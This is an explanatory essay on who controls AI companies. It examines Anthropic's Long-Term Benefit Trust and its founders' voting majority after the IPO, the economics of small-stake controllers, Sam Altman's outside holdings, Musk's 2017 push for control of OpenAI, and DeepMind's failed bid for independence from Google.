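It is less clear who would make the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he did not think he had seen an explicit rule leaving such decisions to the board. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, by contrast, has explicit power to halt a release. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them and hope the new directors would act.

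### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats, and the trustees fill vacancies by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Anthropic has said the selection takes place "in consultation with" the company. Shareholders and the public have no vote on it. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supports effective altruism projects.

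Only Shah, who chairs the trust, was still a trustee in October 2026. Lichtenberg names the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was vacant. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and now attends meetings of OpenAI's company board without a vote, Stokel-Walker reports.

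Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The list of trustees supports him. Anthropic says it intends the trust to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four made their name in that field, as Christiano had. A trustee can choose a good director without being able to test a model. Bernanke, as Anthropic emphasised when he joined, ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and he knows about making decisions under pressure. But trustees without technical knowledge may depend more on the company to tell them when a model is dangerous.

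Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He pointed out that the founders took part in choosing the first trustees, which could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trust's independence. Since each group of trustees picks the next, the founders' early influence could last a long time.

In August 2026 one trustee left to take an executive post at Anthropic. The trust's rules bar trustees from having a financial interest in the company while they serve, but a trustee who hopes to work there later has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. The departure shows that financial independence during a trustee's term is not enough to ensure independence, though it is not evidence that the prospect of a job affected any decision.

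### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and thought it was unlikely to get the design right the first time. Most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But from the start, the design also included "failsafe" provisions that would let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

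In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who designed the trust explained that the required supermajority would grow over time. They reasoned that as the technology became more powerful, the company would have more experience with the trust and more need to commit to it.

Anthropic did not announce how large these supermajorities were. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the company had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If shareholders could abolish the trust whenever it opposed them, its board seats would protect the public only when shareholders did not strongly object to the outcome.

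The strength of this objection depends on what percentage of shareholders must agree to act against the trust, and that figure is missing. The trust would be fragile if 60% were enough, but a single large investor or a few founders could protect it if 90% were needed. In June, Fortune (2026) still described the investors' power as a "kill switch", though the paper it was covering judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

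The override was not in the certificate of incorporation that loops examined in October. The certificate let the trust's special stock become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Loops concluded that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the then-unpublished trust agreement. The trust also appeared to be party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might have restricted its choice of directors. Loops called on Anthropic to publish both documents.

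The IPO changed who could overrule the trust. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can do so together. This gives a purpose to Class E, the employee stock that votes only on certain limited matters. The founders' 50.1% is enough to decide ordinary shareholder votes, but they also need employees' support to overrule the trust.

How hard that would be depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need and which of the trust's powers they could then change. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because changes need substantial agreement from several parties. A requirement for broad staff support could stop founders who had lost their employees' confidence, but it would do less to stop popular founders in a dispute with trustees whom most employees had never met.

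### Measuring the control gap

The founder share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the general vote, about four times their 12.6% share of the company's value. The difference, or control gap, is 37.5 percentage points.

The ratio grows quickly if the founders keep their pledges to give away 80% of their stock. The table includes only the votes of the founder share. For comparison, the last column shows the votes the founders would have if Anthropic had instead given each of their shares ten votes and every other share one, with the founders' shares dropping to one vote when donated.

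| Founders' position | Share of value | Votes from the founder share | Control gap | Votes ÷ value | Votes with ten-vote shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the IPO | 12.6% | 50.1% | 37.5 points | 4 | 59% |
| After giving away 80% | 2.5% | 50.1% | 47.6 points | 20 | 21% |
| After giving away 98% | 0.25% | 50.1% | 49.8 points | 199 | 2.5% |

With ten-vote shares, the founders would have started with about the same power as they have now, but they would have lost their majority by keeping their pledges. The founder share lets them give away most of their fortunes without giving up control. This makes the pledges easier to keep, but weaker evidence that the founders are willing to give up power.

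The gap also means that other shareholders would bear most of the financial loss from a bad decision by the founders. If the founders used their votes to make a choice that reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, their own shares would lose about $1.3 billion in value today, or about $250 million after the 80% gifts.

Counting the founders' ordinary shares raises their votes from 50.1% to nearly 59% and the ratio to about 4.7. If the founders gave away 80% of those shares, their votes would fall to about 52%, unless they kept the right to vote the donated stock. Dario Amodei keeps that right over shares that two charities hold, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

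### Other companies with unequal votes

Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of Meta's votes and less than 15% of its value, so his share of the votes is at least 3.3 times his share of the value. Elon Musk has about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes. If every SpaceX share carries either one vote or ten, the shares he votes must make up at least 32% of the company, so the ratio is at most 2.6. By this measure, the gap at Anthropic is already wider than at SpaceX, and it would be far wider than at either company if Anthropic's founders kept their pledges.

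Zuckerberg and Musk each control a company alone, while Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and do not choose most of the board. Zuckerberg and Musk also hold much larger percentage stakes in their companies. Their extra votes are attached to shares, so they would lose control if they sold enough stock. Someone with ten-vote shares needs at least 9% of a company's stock to outvote holders with one vote per share.

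The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve the new structure. The closest model for the founder share is Palantir, a data analysis company whose three founders also have a special class of stock, Class F. The votes attached to Class F adjust as other stock changes, so the founders keep just under half of the total votes as long as they hold a minimum number of shares. Anthropic set its founders' portion at just above half.

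Anthropic's trust resembles the Ochs-Sulzberger family trust, which owns most of a special class of New York Times Company stock. That class elects about 70% of the directors, and public shareholders elect the rest. The family wants to protect the newspaper's independence from investors who care only about profit. But the family trust's trustees are family members, and the family benefits when the company does well. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they have less reason to favour profit, but they also lose no money if they choose bad directors.

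Unequal voting rights have become common among companies going public. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all IPOs that year, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

Ritter also found, in data going back to 1980, that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is some comfort to Anthropic's investors, but it doesn't show that founder control improves returns. Founders of the most sought-after companies can most easily insist on extra votes, and their companies might have done well anyway. Ritter's figures are also of little use for judging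 founders who would keep their votes after giving away nearly all their stock.

### Does the design weaken investors or the trust?

Anthropic prepared the extra votes to help protect its founders from outside shareholder pressure, people familiar with the plan told Weinberg and Pau. Without those votes, the founders, with 12.6%, would have depended on other shareholders, and investors impatient for profit could have used three board seats and every general vote to push for faster releases. With the founder share, even a bidder who bought every Class A share on the market could not control the general vote.

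Investors object that nobody can remove the founders' majority if they run the company badly. Wise (2026) writes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that "no one will be able to outvote" the seven founders. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for listed companies, including having a majority of independent directors. Large investors have campaigned against unequal voting rights for years, but they keep buying shares in companies that have them.

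Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for its stock. Even if it did, the IPO was still the largest on record. Buyers paid $93.5 billion knowing about the founders' votes, though it is impossible to know whether they would have paid more for shares with real voting power.

Mowshowitz, who criticizes the arrangement on safety grounds, expects the founders largely to run Anthropic for as long as they keep the founder share, with the trust taking over only after enough of them leave. The trust still has its four seats, but the founders choose the other directors, manage the company, know far more about its models than the trustees do, and have a way to overrule them.

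The same design could also protect the trust from investors. If Mowshowitz is right that overriding the trust now requires support from the founders and employees, investors who want faster growth can no longer abolish it by themselves. That is an improvement for people who trust the founders more than the investors, but a loss for those who wanted the trust to restrain the founders.

The employees could therefore have the deciding votes in a serious dispute between the founders and the trustees. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, and they might refuse to help the founders remove the trustees for being too cautious. But most also own stock that could lose value in a long delay, and when OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, staff with valuable equity pressed for his return.

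## Does a small stake make a leader more trustworthy or less accountable?

Anthropic's founders have most of the general shareholder vote but only an eighth of the company's value, and Altman runs OpenAI with almost no stake in it. A leader with a small stake has less reason to sell a dangerous product, because they gain little from the sale, but also less reason to avoid damaging the company, because they lose little when it suffers.

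### The disinterest argument

When Altman told senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, he implied an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Decisions that raise an AI company's profits sometimes make its products less safe.
2. People who stand to gain money from a decision tend to judge it too favourably, even when they try to be fair.
3. The smaller a leader's stake, the less the leader gains and the weaker this bias.
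4. So a leader with a small stake will make better decisions when profit and safety conflict.

Tracy Barba, who works on the ethics of venture capital at Santa Clara University, warned Goldman and colleagues that investors and company leaders may begin to put financial returns ahead of AI's long-term effects on society. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in 2017 that their expected equity had swayed them, which supports her concern about company leaders.

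If the disinterest argument is right, performance pay, the usual remedy for bad management, could make matters worse. Alvin Chen and Michael Wittry asked on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2025 what happens when such pay aligns managers with shareholders but creates a new conflict between the company and society. Anthropic fully accepted the disinterest argument for its trustees, who may hold no financial interest in the company, but not for its founders.

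### The agency argument

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that company directors could not be expected to watch over other people's money with "the same anxious vigilance" as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) modeled this problem formally in *Theory of the Firm*. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the company's money on a grander office loses the whole dollar. An owner who has sold 5% of the shares loses only 95 cents, and the other shareholders lose the rest. A manager who owns a given fraction of the company bears the same fraction of each dollar spent this way.

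The office is an example of a private benefit of control, something a controller gains from deciding that other shareholders do not share. Jensen and Meckling's other examples include buying supplies from friends and giving company money to charity. If *B* is what the private benefit is worth to the controller and *L* is what it costs the company, a controller who weighs only these two things goes ahead when:

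**B > a × L**

The largest loss the controller would accept is therefore *B* ÷ *a*. The table applies the formula to several stakes.

| Economic stake | Controller's part of a $100 billion loss | Largest company loss worth causing for a $100 million benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28.2% (Zuckerberg before Facebook's IPO) | $28.2 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 12.6% (Anthropic's seven founders together) | $12.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
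| 1.8% (one Anthropic founder) | $1.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 0.36% (the same founder after giving away 80%) | $0.36 billion | $28 billion |
| 0% | nothing | no limit |

The last column grows faster as the stake shrinks. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, calculate that for a $100 million benefit, cutting a stake from 30% to 25% raises the tolerable loss by $67 million, while cutting it from 10% to 5% raises the loss by $1 billion.

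A small stake does not by itself make a leader dangerous to shareholders. Many chief executives own very little of their companies, but shareholders can replace them, and so can a bidder who buys the company. A majority owner is safe from removal but bears most of the loss from a bad decision. Bebchuk and Kastiel are concerned about controllers who face neither restraint. Their argument depends on three premises: control brings private benefits, the controller bears little of the loss, and nobody can remove the controller.

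Anthropic's founders fit the second premise better than the third, since the trust's directors could dismiss any of them from their jobs. If Amodei wanted to pursue a costly project for his own prestige, he would also need the votes of three other founders, who would bear their 1.8% of the loss without sharing the prestige. That protection disappears if most of the founders want the same thing.

### Conscience and vanity cost the same

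*B* in the formula can be unselfish. Suppose it is the amount a founder would personally give up to spare the public a serious risk, and that delaying a dangerous model would reduce Anthropic's value by $100 billion. A founder with a 1.8% stake would lose $1.8 billion, so they would agree to the delay if *B* were more than that. After they give away 80% of their shares, *B* would only have to exceed $0.36 billion. For a founder with Zuckerberg's 28.2%, it would have to exceed $28.2 billion.

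Bebchuk and Kastiel write that a controller might choose a strategy that loses money to improve their own legacy or move the world in a direction they favour. The other shareholders would lose money whether the founder was conscientious or vain.

Suppose two founders each own 0.36% of their companies. One would give up $1 billion to avoid endangering the public, and the other would give up $1 billion to be remembered as the inventor of AGI. If getting what they want costs each company $100 billion, both founders will go ahead, because each personally loses only $360 million. If they still owned 1.8%, each would lose $1.8 billion, and neither would go ahead. A smaller stake therefore makes a leader's decisions depend more on their own values and less on what is profitable.

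So the disinterest argument needs another premise, that the leader cares about safety more than about the other things a controller might want. With that premise, the formula is an argument for giving votes to people with small stakes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a theory by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that supports this. Shareholders who dislike a harmful strategy may still sell to a bidder who plans to pursue it, because a single small vote will not change the outcome and so they do not feel responsible. A founder with a majority of the votes decides the outcome and cannot avoid responsibility in this way. Hart and Zingales suggest unequal voting rights as one protection for a company's principles, but they assume that the founder wants to keep those principles.

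### A small percentage can be a large fortune

The third premise of the disinterest argument, that a smaller stake means a weaker bias, fails if "smaller" refers to a percentage rather than an amount of money. At the IPO price, each Anthropic founder's 1.8% was worth about $20 billion, probably most of what they owned, so a founder deciding whether to delay a model has a lot of money at risk.

Giving most of it away may not help as much as the table suggests. At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so a $100 billion loss would take 9% off the value of a founder's shares, whether they were worth $20 billion or $4 billion. A founder with a fifth of the wealth may also be willing to pay only a fifth as much for the same good cause. *B* and *a* × *L* would then fall by the same proportion, and the founder would make the same decision as before.

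Another possibility is that money stops mattering much to people this rich. A person with $4 billion can already buy nearly anything, and Altman says there is nothing more he wants to buy. If the founders feel the same, a stake of any size has little influence on them, which weakens both arguments. Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula measures dollars, so it cannot show which of these descriptions fits a particular founder.

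A donor may also want the gift to be large. The $100 billion loss would cut the seven founders' promised donations by about $10 billion. A founder who expects that money to save lives could care about the share price as much as someone who plans to keep every share, and might find it easier to justify chasing a high price. If a founder values a dollar for charity as highly as a dollar of their own, their effective stake is still 1.8% after the pledge. The conflict weakens only after the charities have sold the stock, because the size of the gift then no longer depends on Anthropic.

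### Power and reputation

Things other than money can also bias leaders. Control of a leading AI company brings influence over governments, a place in history and the chance to shape a powerful technology, even to a leader who owns no shares. A chief executive may delay a model to be known as responsible, or rush it to be first.

In 2017, Altman's colleagues Brockman and Sutskever asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it affected his "political goals". Altman explained at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that he had been thinking of running for governor of California, according to The Mendocino Voice. He has since said that power would be closer to the truth than money as the reason he does the job.

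In the same interview, according to Dina, Altman promised that OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price once it went public, and that it was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could. Asked what would happen if the stock dropped, he answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." A disinterested leader would talk this way, but Altman would lose almost no money if keeping the promise made the share price fall.

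### Altman's outside investments

A document shown at the trial listed Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Those holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). Forbes put his whole fortune at about $4 billion.

| Company | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
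| --- | --- | --- |
| Helion Energy, which is developing fusion power | about $1.7 billion | 2024 agreement on future energy, and a second agreement in March 2026 |
| Stripe, financial software | $633 million | A business deal |
| Retro Biosciences, anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | A business deal |
| Cerebras, chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit, social media | more than $600 million at its 2024 IPO, sold by the end of 2025 | $200 million data deal in 2024 |

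Helion is the most important of these. GeekWire reports that Altman testified he owned roughly a third of it. He had chaired its board since 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021. Helion has no revenue, and OpenAI has never bought power from it. But a promise of business from a large customer can raise the value of a company whose worth depends on future sales. The House Oversight Committee raised this concern in a May 2026 letter to Altman, saying it wanted to ensure that charitable funds were not used to inflate the value of companies in which executives had an interest.

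Suppose OpenAI overpaid Helion by $300 million. Altman's third of Helion would gain about $100 million, while his near-zero stake in OpenAI would lose almost nothing. If he held the 7% of OpenAI that its board reportedly considered giving him in 2024, that stake would lose $21 million and he would still come out $79 million ahead. In a simple transfer between two companies, a person gains whenever they own a larger fraction of the one that receives the money, so Altman would lose money only if he owned more than a third of OpenAI.

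The size of a contract can be a misleading guide to how much a leader stands to gain from it. The Cerebras deal was worth $10 billion, but even if it had doubled the value of Altman's shares in Cerebras, he would have gained only $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his fortune.

In his defence, Altman says he disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside where appropriate. He told the court that he was "recused from it on both sides" when Helion and OpenAI made their 2024 agreement, and he did not sign it. He said the recusal covered the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms. But he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. Such a recommendation from a leader can influence colleagues long before a formal vote.

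Altman was more directly involved in the Reddit deal, which he helped negotiate while he still held his stake. He said the talks grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board asked him to take part because he knew the background best, and that other people were in the room. The board approved the final terms.

The evidence shows that Altman had conflicts of interest and that his recusals left him room to influence deals, but it doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid anyone. Musk's lawyer presented the holdings to win a lawsuit, and the jury never reached the merits. Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to examine the matter before OpenAI goes public. The commission declined to comment.

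It also weakens the argument that Altman is disinterested. He said he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. If demand for AI keeps growing, a company that hopes to sell electricity to data centres becomes more valuable, so he could profit from rapid growth in AI without owning any of OpenAI. He left Helion's board in March 2026 but still had his shares.

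### What happens when controllers own little

Unequal voting rights can let a leader keep control of a company with a small stake. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *How to Control Controller Conflicts* (2025) notes that Google and Meta, which both have unequal voting rights, had a combined market value of about $4 trillion. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined the 122 American companies in the Russell 3000, a broad stock index, that in 2017 had both unequal votes and a controller nobody could outvote. In more than 80% of them, the controller could keep control with a stake below 10%, and in more than 30%, with a stake below 5%. The companies' rules allowed stakes this small, but many of the controllers still owned far more.

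Some families have kept fixed shares of the vote for decades, much as Anthropic's founders plan to do. The Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford, although its economic stake fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015. At Comcast, a cable company, the founding family has a third of the votes but less than 1% of the equity.

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compared American companies whose shares carried unequal votes between 1995 and 2002. They found strong evidence that companies had a higher market value relative to their assets when insiders owned more of the company, and a lower one when insiders held more of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel report that the relationship gets steeper as the stake shrinks, as their formula predicts.

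Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) used the same sample to investigate how the value was lost. The wider the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake, the more chief executives were paid and the more often they made acquisitions that lost shareholders money. Investors also valued each dollar of the company's cash less, presumably because they expected managers to waste some of it. Outside the United States, one study cited by Bebchuk and Kastiel found that firms controlled by families with minority stakes were about half as likely as others to be taken over. Other effects were small. In a French sample, the stock market's reaction to acquisitions was 0.4% worse when the gap was one standard deviation wider.

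These are mostly correlations, so other features of the companies could explain them. Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this with a statistical method that isolates outside influences on whether a company has unequal voting rights. Their estimates were similar but less certain.

Jay Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks after their IPOs. This can be consistent with the evidence above, because Ritter measured returns after the sale, while Gompers and colleagues measured how much companies were worth. Jensen and Meckling showed that if buyers foresee how a manager will behave, they pay less for the shares, so the founder who sells them bears the expected cost of that behavior. Investors who bought at a discount can then earn good returns even if the company is worth less than it would be under better governance.

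In theory, founder control may also have some benefit, because a founder whom nobody can remove can pursue a long-term plan that outsiders do not yet understand. *The Control Risk Premium* describes a rival view in which controllers use their votes to supervise managers on behalf of all shareholders. If that view is right, controllers should keep large economic stakes, which fits Musk at SpaceX much better than Anthropic's founders.

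A larger stake also has a drawback, because it ties more of a manager's wealth to one company. In *Payout Taxation and Corporate Investment*, Ma studied a 2003 American cut in dividend taxes, which let managers keep more of what their shares paid. Managers' incentives improved, which increased innovation, but they also became more averse to risk and shifted towards more incremental projects that were less likely to lose money. At an AI company, a new product could be safe in this commercial sense and still endanger the public.

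### Do managers with small stakes do more good?

The same tax cut allowed a more direct test of whether managers with small stakes act on conscience more readily because it costs them less money. Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, studied 503 large American companies. The top tax rate on dividends fell from 35% to 15%, so a manager in that bracket kept 85 cents of each dollar of dividends instead of 65. In effect, the manager's stake grew by nearly a third without their buying any shares.

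If social responsibility is partly a private benefit to managers, they should do less of it when they have more of their own money at stake. Cheng and colleagues measured social responsibility using a ratings firm's count of each company's strengths and weaknesses in areas such as the environment and employee relations. They expected it to fall most where managers had middling stakes, because the tax cut hardly affects managers who own almost nothing, and those who own a lot should already be doing little wasteful giving.

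The results mostly agreed with that prediction. By the end of 2004, ratings at companies with middling stakes had fallen by 0.14 standard deviations more than at those with low stakes, and by 0.22 more than at those with high stakes. By 2006 those gaps were 0.10 and 0.29. In a second test, companies where a shareholder proposal for better governance narrowly passed improved their ratings more slowly afterwards than those where one narrowly failed. The published version, by Cheng, Hong and Shue (2023), adds that the market value of companies with middling stakes rose relative to others after the tax cut, but describes the wider evidence as mixed.

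Masulis and Reza (2022) found a similar pattern in corporate donations. Companies gave less and invested more both after the tax cut and after hedge funds pressured their managers.

The median stake in Cheng and colleagues' "high" group was only 2.1% for the top five executives combined. Bebchuk and Kastiel would call that "tiny". Their standards differ partly because Cheng and colleagues studied managers whom shareholders can remove, while Bebchuk and Kastiel studied controllers whom nobody can outvote. But 2.1% of a very large company is still a great deal of money, which is another reason to doubt that Anthropic's founders are financially disinterested.

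### Applying this to companies with a public mission

Almost all of these studies measure success by how shareholders fare. Cheng and colleagues consider it an improvement when a manager stops spending on social goals after gaining a larger stake. Someone worried about AI could read the same result as a warning that more equity would make leaders less willing to pay for safety. The evidence supports the view that stakes change behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the change is good for the public.

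The evidence also applies imperfectly to AI companies. The ratings covered things like employee relations and pollution, and nobody has measured how a leader's stake affects decisions about dangerous AI models. No company in these samples combined a founder majority in the general vote with a trust that elects most of the board, as Anthropic does. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's definitions, Anthropic's founders are small-minority controllers now and would be tiny-minority controllers if they keep their pledges.

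Altman has no controlling votes, so on paper he resembles the replaceable manager of an ordinary company. But Aggarwal and Eldar argue in *Disproportionate Influence* (2026) that some founders who run their companies dominate them through their personal brands, despite owning minority stakes. The threat of removal restrains a leader much less if the board fears what would happen to the company without them.

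Courts could supply some of the missing discipline, but on behalf of shareholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma* argues that judges should review decisions more closely at companies where controllers with small stakes can remove directors, even when no conflict of interest is obvious. At a company with a mission, closer review could catch a founder enriching a friend, but it could also lead judges to question a costly safety delay. Delaware has recently loosened its rules instead, and Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Controllers Unbound*, expect this to give controllers large private benefits and impose even larger costs on investors.

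### Harm that shareholders do not bear

The formula compares the controller's private benefit with the controller's share of the company's loss. It leaves out harm to people outside the company, however large the controller's stake is. Even a sole owner, who bears all of *L*, can ignore that harm unless it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers, or unless the owner cares about the people harmed.

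Whether a larger stake helps outsiders therefore depends on whether the company suffers along with them.

| Decision | Effect on the company | Effect on the public | What a larger stake does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip a test to release a model sooner | Gains $10 billion | Loses $50 billion | Gives the leader more reason to skip it |
| Delay a model to make it safer | Loses $10 billion | Gains $50 billion | Gives the leader more reason to refuse |
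| Pay for security that prevents a ruinous theft | Gains $10 billion | Gains $50 billion | Gives the leader more reason to pay |

The sums are hypothetical. In the first two cases, a founder with 1.8% would be $180 million better off making the choice that is worse for the public, and a leader with no stake would gain nothing from it, so the disinterest argument holds for those decisions. In the third, the same choice is good for both the company and the public, but a leader with no stake has less reason to make the effort. This carelessness may be as great a danger as greed. Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict might be that managers with smaller stakes put less effort into difficult new work.

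A stake of any size gives its owner a weaker incentive to prevent very large disasters, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and bankrupted Anthropic, its shareholders would together lose about $1.1 trillion at the IPO price. Other people would bear the remaining $3.9 trillion, and no shareholder would have a financial reason to prevent that part of the damage.

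Anthropic's filing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg notes. Investors can at least ask for a lower share price to compensate for those risks, but people who bought no shares face the same risks without that option.

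## Who prevailed when leaders, boards and owners clashed

Holding a leader accountable requires being able to learn what the leader did, demand reasons for it, and remove or overrule the leader. It's possible to have one of these abilities without the others. A journalist may learn that an AI company skipped a safety test but be unable to make anyone explain why. A board may have the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but rely on that person for most of what it knows about the company.

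Legal powers can also fail when someone tries to use them. OpenAI's founders fought over control in 2017, DeepMind's founders spent years seeking independence from Google, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023. Google was the only party in these disputes that had the legal power to decide and also got its way.

### Musk's attempt to control OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit without shares, and its founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise far more money. Musk wanted most of it. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had early on suggested taking 90% of the equity, DW reports. By September, Shivon Zilis thought Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake of between 50% and 60%, according to messages that OpenAI published. Brockman told the court that he and Sutskever had proposed a bare majority for Musk and 11% each for themselves, according to Local News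 Matters. That would have left a little over a quarter for everyone else, including Altman and the staff.

According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said he wanted $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars and needed full control because lacking it had hurt him before. The founders asked what would happen to control after his death. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls Musk answering that he hadn't thought about it much but might pass it to his children.

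On 13 September Musk emailed a plan for the board. As the main investor, he would appoint four directors, and the common shareholders would elect three, in practice Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. At 16, his share of the votes would fall to a quarter.

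The plan also required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one, which made this promise hard to rely on. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so any two of Musk's four directors could reject a candidate. He could have kept his four-to-three majority indefinitely by rejecting every candidate. Musk did not expect such a fight, because in his experience boards of sensible people almost never split over a single vote.

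A week later Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They feared that he would keep his power as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it a bad idea to build another company in which one person could become a dictator if he chose to.

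Musk had assured them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company on the verge of AGI would matter far more than any individual in it.

Nine minutes after Brockman and Sutskever sent the email, Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. That autumn, through Zilis, he asked for two more board seats and a promise that they would not quit for some time or recruit each other's colleagues, but they never agreed. By November he was pressing them to merge OpenAI into Tesla. Brockman wrote in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out". They considered removing Musk from the board, but Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong. Musk resigned in February 2018.

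Brockman and Sutskever learned what Musk wanted because he had to negotiate with them to get it. They could also demand his reasons, although they admitted they had kept quiet about their worries for fear of losing him. The new company needed everyone's consent, so either side could refuse but neither could overrule the other. They denied Musk control but lost their largest donor as a result. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said he had provided 70% of OpenAI's cash. His past donations gave him no shares and no vote over the company, so his financial leverage came from the money he had not yet given.

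Most of this account comes from documents that OpenAI selected while Musk was suing it. Musk's lawyers picked out other passages, including one in which Brockman wrote that turning the non-profit into a for-profit company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that Brockman was considering what would be wrong if they first accepted Musk's terms, which they never did. The 2026 verdict that Musk had sued too late left that dispute undecided. Musk said he would appeal, calling the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer (Fortune, 2026).

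### DeepMind's bid for independence

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London and sold it to Google in 2014. They then tried for years to win back some independence. One proposal was to give the laboratory a non-profit legal structure, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarises reporting by Parmy Olson in *The Wall Street Journal*. The founders thought a single company should not own AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

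Google refused. Fudzilla reported that Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks were over, and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Suleyman, who had by then moved from DeepMind to Google, was a member. Such a board can learn a great deal about a laboratory and demand explanations from its researchers, but its members have little reason to overrule their own employer, whose use of AI they are supposed to question.

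The founders had sold their votes along with their shares. They could still threaten to resign and perhaps take some researchers with them, and a public quarrel would have embarrassed Google. But Google owned the laboratory's research and covered its large losses, so founders who left would have had to start again without that research or Google's money. Under the proposal, Google would have given up control of a business it had bought and was still funding, and it is hard to see what the founders could have offered in return.

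DeepMind's founders had been in a much stronger position before the sale, when Google needed their signatures, but they were trying to recover control after Google already had it. Brockman and Sutskever, by contrast, raised their objections while Musk still had no shares in the company they were designing.

DeepMind has since become less independent. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nobody took over his title, and Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit as a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Hassabis presented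 his move as his own decision, to leave himself time for larger questions, and Google described his new role as an expanded one.

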